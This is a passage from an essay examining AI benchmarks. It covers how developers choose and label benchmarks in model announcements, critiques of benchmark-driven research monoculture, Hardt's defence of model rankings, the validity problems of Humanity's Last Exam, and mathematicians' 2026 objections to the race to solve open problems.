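If the records on a benchmark are 55%, 60% and 65%, each five-point gain counts as half the improvement, whether the ceiling is 66% or 100%. The method can therefore describe the pace of past progress on very different tests, but not how much progress remains. The study also had to leave out benchmarks that researchers solved or abandoned within a year, so the 35% is not the share of all benchmarks that saturate.

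### What companies announce

By 2025 many people first learned what a new model could do from its developer's blog. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) lists the 231 benchmarks that 11 leading developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 39% appeared in the announcement of just one model. The most common was AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students, which appeared in 47% of the announcements. The fifteenth most common appeared in 16%. Someone comparing two companies' models would often have found few benchmarks in common.

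Developers also disagreed about what the tests measured. The LiveCodeBench paper calls the benchmark a test of coding, but only 54% of announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI first called it a coding test and later used it as evidence of "Cost-efficient Intelligence". GPQA Diamond, the benchmark most popular with Western developers, consists of hard questions in chemistry, physics and biology. Researchers built it for experiments on how people can supervise an AI system whose answers they can't check, though a high score may still be evidence of scientific ability.

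Many of the benchmarks came from the industry itself. Across all 231 benchmarks, 44% of authors worked in industry and 39% in universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49% and 33%. Baack and colleagues see a trend, but their data cover announcements from only one year. Companies can promote their own new tests immediately, while academic tests may take longer to spread, and this would produce the same difference even without a trend.

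Developers had at least partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own results, and OpenAI alone had created ten. Developers can have good reasons to create their own, since a company knows what its customers ask for, and public tests may have become too easy. But the company also decides whether to publish a disappointing score. None of the 231 benchmarks tested safety or bias, which developers usually cover in separate technical documents that fewer people read. Abdu and Jacobs point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that many policy proposals now rely on evaluations of this kind, which gives the companies that design and market them more power over policy.

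To decide which developers were leading, Baack's group relied partly on Chatbot Arena, whose operator sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

### Fast progress and a single way of knowing

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that benchmarks explain both why AI advanced so quickly and why its research became so uniform. They base this on interviews with researchers, officials and executives, and on publication counts.

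Their account begins with how funders judged AI before there were shared tests. In the 1960s, a DARPA official's motto was "Fund people, not projects!", and a few elite groups received large grants with few conditions. As late as the 1980s, some programme managers lacked the expertise to assess the work, so they watched how confidently a speaker presented it and how the other grant holders in the room reacted.

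Many linguists had dismissed the statistical approach to speech as "dumb engineering", and years of debate had not settled the matter. DARPA's speech contests provided better evidence. In the first, in 1987, a statistical program from the contractor BBN narrowly beat a Carnegie Mellon program that used hand-written rules. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach won clearly.

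A benchmark usually rewards only accuracy, but scientists also value explanations, simplicity and methods that need little data. Through the 1990s and 2000s, the field's journals and theories still encouraged these other qualities. For example, papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed how well a method learned from few examples. Tables that listed only accuracy later replaced most of these graphs.

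After 2012, researchers found they could reliably improve accuracy with larger neural networks and more data, and the biggest technology companies had the most computers and data. A researcher who needed a record score to get published took the least risk by starting from the current best system and changing it slightly. Publications on neural networks multiplied from 2013, while those on other methods stayed level. Koch and Peterson call the result an epistemic monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows a lot of one crop at the expense of variety.

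Their account of the incentives is convincing, but their claim that benchmarking was a main cause of the monoculture is less so. Graphics processors, web data and the companies' large budgets all favoured neural networks, and might have made them dominant under any system of evaluation. Neural networks were out of fashion in the 2000s, and benchmarks helped them win acceptance. A field that relied on reputation might have ignored them for longer. Benchmarks can also score efficiency, since a contest's sponsor could reward accuracy per unit of electricity or per training example.

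### Hardt's defence of rankings

Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concedes nearly everything the critics say. His essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept their test data locked away. Instead they put it on the internet and tested their systems on it repeatedly, which should have made the results worthless.

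Hardt defends benchmarks on the grounds that their rankings of models survive on new data. Models scored lower on new photographs than on ImageNet's own, but their order held up. For a harder test, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy material from the web that was similar in size to ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs finished in the same order. Hardt concludes that a benchmark's useful scientific product is its ranking of models, and that the scores mean much less.

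The stable ranking on ImageNot answers the charge that the contests picked the wrong winners, but Koch and Peterson are more concerned about methods that nobody developed. Researchers tested only designs that had succeeded in the ImageNet era, so we can't tell from the ranking how a neglected approach would have done with ten years of work and the same budgets. The ranking also measures only accuracy. Hardt and his opponents could both be right, and I think they mostly are about image recognition.

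Hardt himself thinks language models have weakened his case. Developers train them on much of the internet, and outsiders don't know how much of that material resembles the test. A worse model can rank first because its training data was more like the test. He proposes training every model on the same practice material before testing it, though many companies do not give outsiders enough access to do this.

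Language benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, which creates a problem familiar from elections. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks and loses on the other two. Then somebody adds model C, which comes last on the first three tasks and between B and A on the other two.

| Model | Average rank before C joins | Average rank after C joins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 1.8 |
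| B | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| C | – | 2.6 |

B is now ahead of A, although neither has changed any answers and C is the worst of the three. Averaging the scores instead of the ranks avoids this reversal, but it gives more weight to tasks on which scores vary widely. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can change the order at the top in practice too.

His last worry is that people will become unable to judge the best models' answers. Other models could judge them, but models tend to favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this bias with a sample of answers that people have checked. But when the models under test are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling that sample would. With 500 human-checked answers, for example, using an AI judge would help at most as much as having people check another 500.

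### From a score to an ability

A claim that a model can reason needs more support than a ranking, which can be useful even if nobody knows quite what the test measures. The measurement specialist Michael Kane proposed treating validity as an argument that leads from a person's answers to a conclusion about the person, with separate evidence for each step. The same approach works for Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in January 2025. Its 2,500 questions come from academics in many subjects, and 41% of the questions are in mathematics. Each question was supposed to have one clear answer that is hard to look up. If a model answered 60% correctly and its maker announced that it reasons like an expert, the maker would need evidence for each step from the score to that claim.

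Scores on Humanity's Last Exam can measure intelligence only if the official answers are correct. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions and found that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of them. If the same share of official answers were wrong across all the chemistry, biology and medicine questions, which make up 18% of the exam, a perfect candidate would lose about five points, even if the official answers in every other subject were correct. That loss matters much more for a model scoring above 90% than for one at 60%.

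The result must also hold for other questions of the same kind. With 2,500 questions, luck typically moves a score of 60% by only about one point. But this calculation assumes a random sample, and the organisers generally kept only questions that leading models of the time had failed. Suppose two equally good models each answer half of a large pool of questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the organisers discard every question the first model gets right, that model scores zero on the rest, while the second still scores about 50%. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but some of the improvement after the exam's release probably came from this selection.

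The correct answers must also come from the ability that the benchmark's maker says it measures. One published question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The answer is hard to find online, but an anatomist who has dissected the bird could give it from memory. Baack and colleagues note more generally that an answer can be hard to find by searching simply because the information is scarce. They examined the five most popular benchmarks of general knowledge, including the one that contains this question, and found that all five distinguish reasoning from knowledge without defining the difference.

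A developer could test this by giving the model all the relevant facts along with each question. If its score rose to nearly 100%, most of its failures were due to gaps in knowledge. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske suggested a more general check in 1959. A test of reasoning should agree closely with other tests of reasoning, even in a different format, and less closely with tests of memory, even in the same format.

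Finally, the ability has to carry over from exam questions to an expert's work, which includes choosing problems and noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. "Humanity's Last Exam" says that a high score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". The exam's name is less cautious, and its creators had originally planned to call it "Humanity's Last Stand".

For the benchmarks that companies highlight most, usually no one has shown that correct answers reflect the ability the benchmark is said to measure. Benchmark designers check their answer keys, though imperfectly, and report margins of error more often than they test whether reasoning or memory produced the score. When companies announce a model, they label the benchmark with an ability, and that label can change from one model to the next, as it did for LiveCodeBench.

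Scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together, which is why Epoch AI can summarise them in one index. A model's score on Humanity's Last Exam is therefore probably some evidence of its general capability. As with IQ, though, the correlation does not establish that a single ability is responsible. It supports the claim that one model is better than another more strongly than the claim that a model reasons like an expert.

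### Mathematicians reject a benchmark

Famous open problems in mathematics avoid several of these difficulties. A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found, and a computer can often check the result. No AI company chose the problems to suit its products. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* attributes the industry's heavy investment in them to the belief that mechanical theorem proving will lead to a more general ability to reason.

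On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, declared that AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark was harming their science. KIberblick's *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (2026) lists Peter Scholze, Maryna Viazovska and Terence Tao among the signatories. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (2026) reports that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. Within a week, the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures.

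The medallists accepted that AI could solve major problems, but objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because whoever solved it had usually found a new method that others could learn and use elsewhere. But an AI company can announce a solution before anyone has identified what is new in it. According to the declaration, companies rush out results without writing them up properly or citing the earlier work they depend on.

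The medallists' complaint is therefore about reactivity more than accuracy. Open problems are about as good a measure as one could ask for of whether AI can solve hard mathematical problems. But the medallists fear that companies competing on that measure will harm mathematics, because a solved problem no longer attracts people to develop the ideas it might have inspired. The Yavapai likewise objected to having their land scored at all.

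Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that these objections "will not age well". In his reply, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he observes that mathematicians have changed their standards of proof and understanding before. They came to accept proofs that rely on computers and the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Groups of mathematicians could work through AI proofs in the same way. Nguyen works for one of the competing companies, but his examples are sound. However, the people who classified the groups took decades and could explain their parts to one another, and the medallists say the companies don't allow that time.

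Another reply is that mathematicians helped to create the benchmark. David Hilbert published his list of unsolved problems in 1900, and a century later the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the Millennium problems. Mathematicians have long given prizes and jobs to people who solve famous problems, so the companies adopted a measure that the profession already used on itself. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) agrees with the medallists about the companies but argues that mathematics has not lived up to its stated goal either. If understanding came first, he writes, the profession would have taken much better care of its students and their ideas. He also finds it ironic that a declaration against haste was written in a hurry. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) regretted the lack of time for wider consultation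 but thought the situation too urgent to wait.

I find the medallists persuasive about the rush. Companies could largely fix it by delaying an announcement until somebody has written up the ideas. The medallists have a weaker case against using open problems as a test, because people who want to know what AI can do will look at its hardest achievements whether or not companies advertise them.

Some mathematicians had already tried to set the test themselves. For a project called First Proof, 11 of them contributed small results from their own unpublished research and posted encrypted proofs, set to unlock in February 2026. The results were lemmas, the minor steps in larger theorems, so they were closer to everyday research than a Millennium problem. Daniel Spielman, one of the 11, complains in Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* that nearly all the papers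 about using language models come from the companies that make them. In First Proof, mathematicians chose the questions instead of those companies, but the project still tested only whether AI could produce proofs, and a correct proof does not guarantee that anyone has understood something new.
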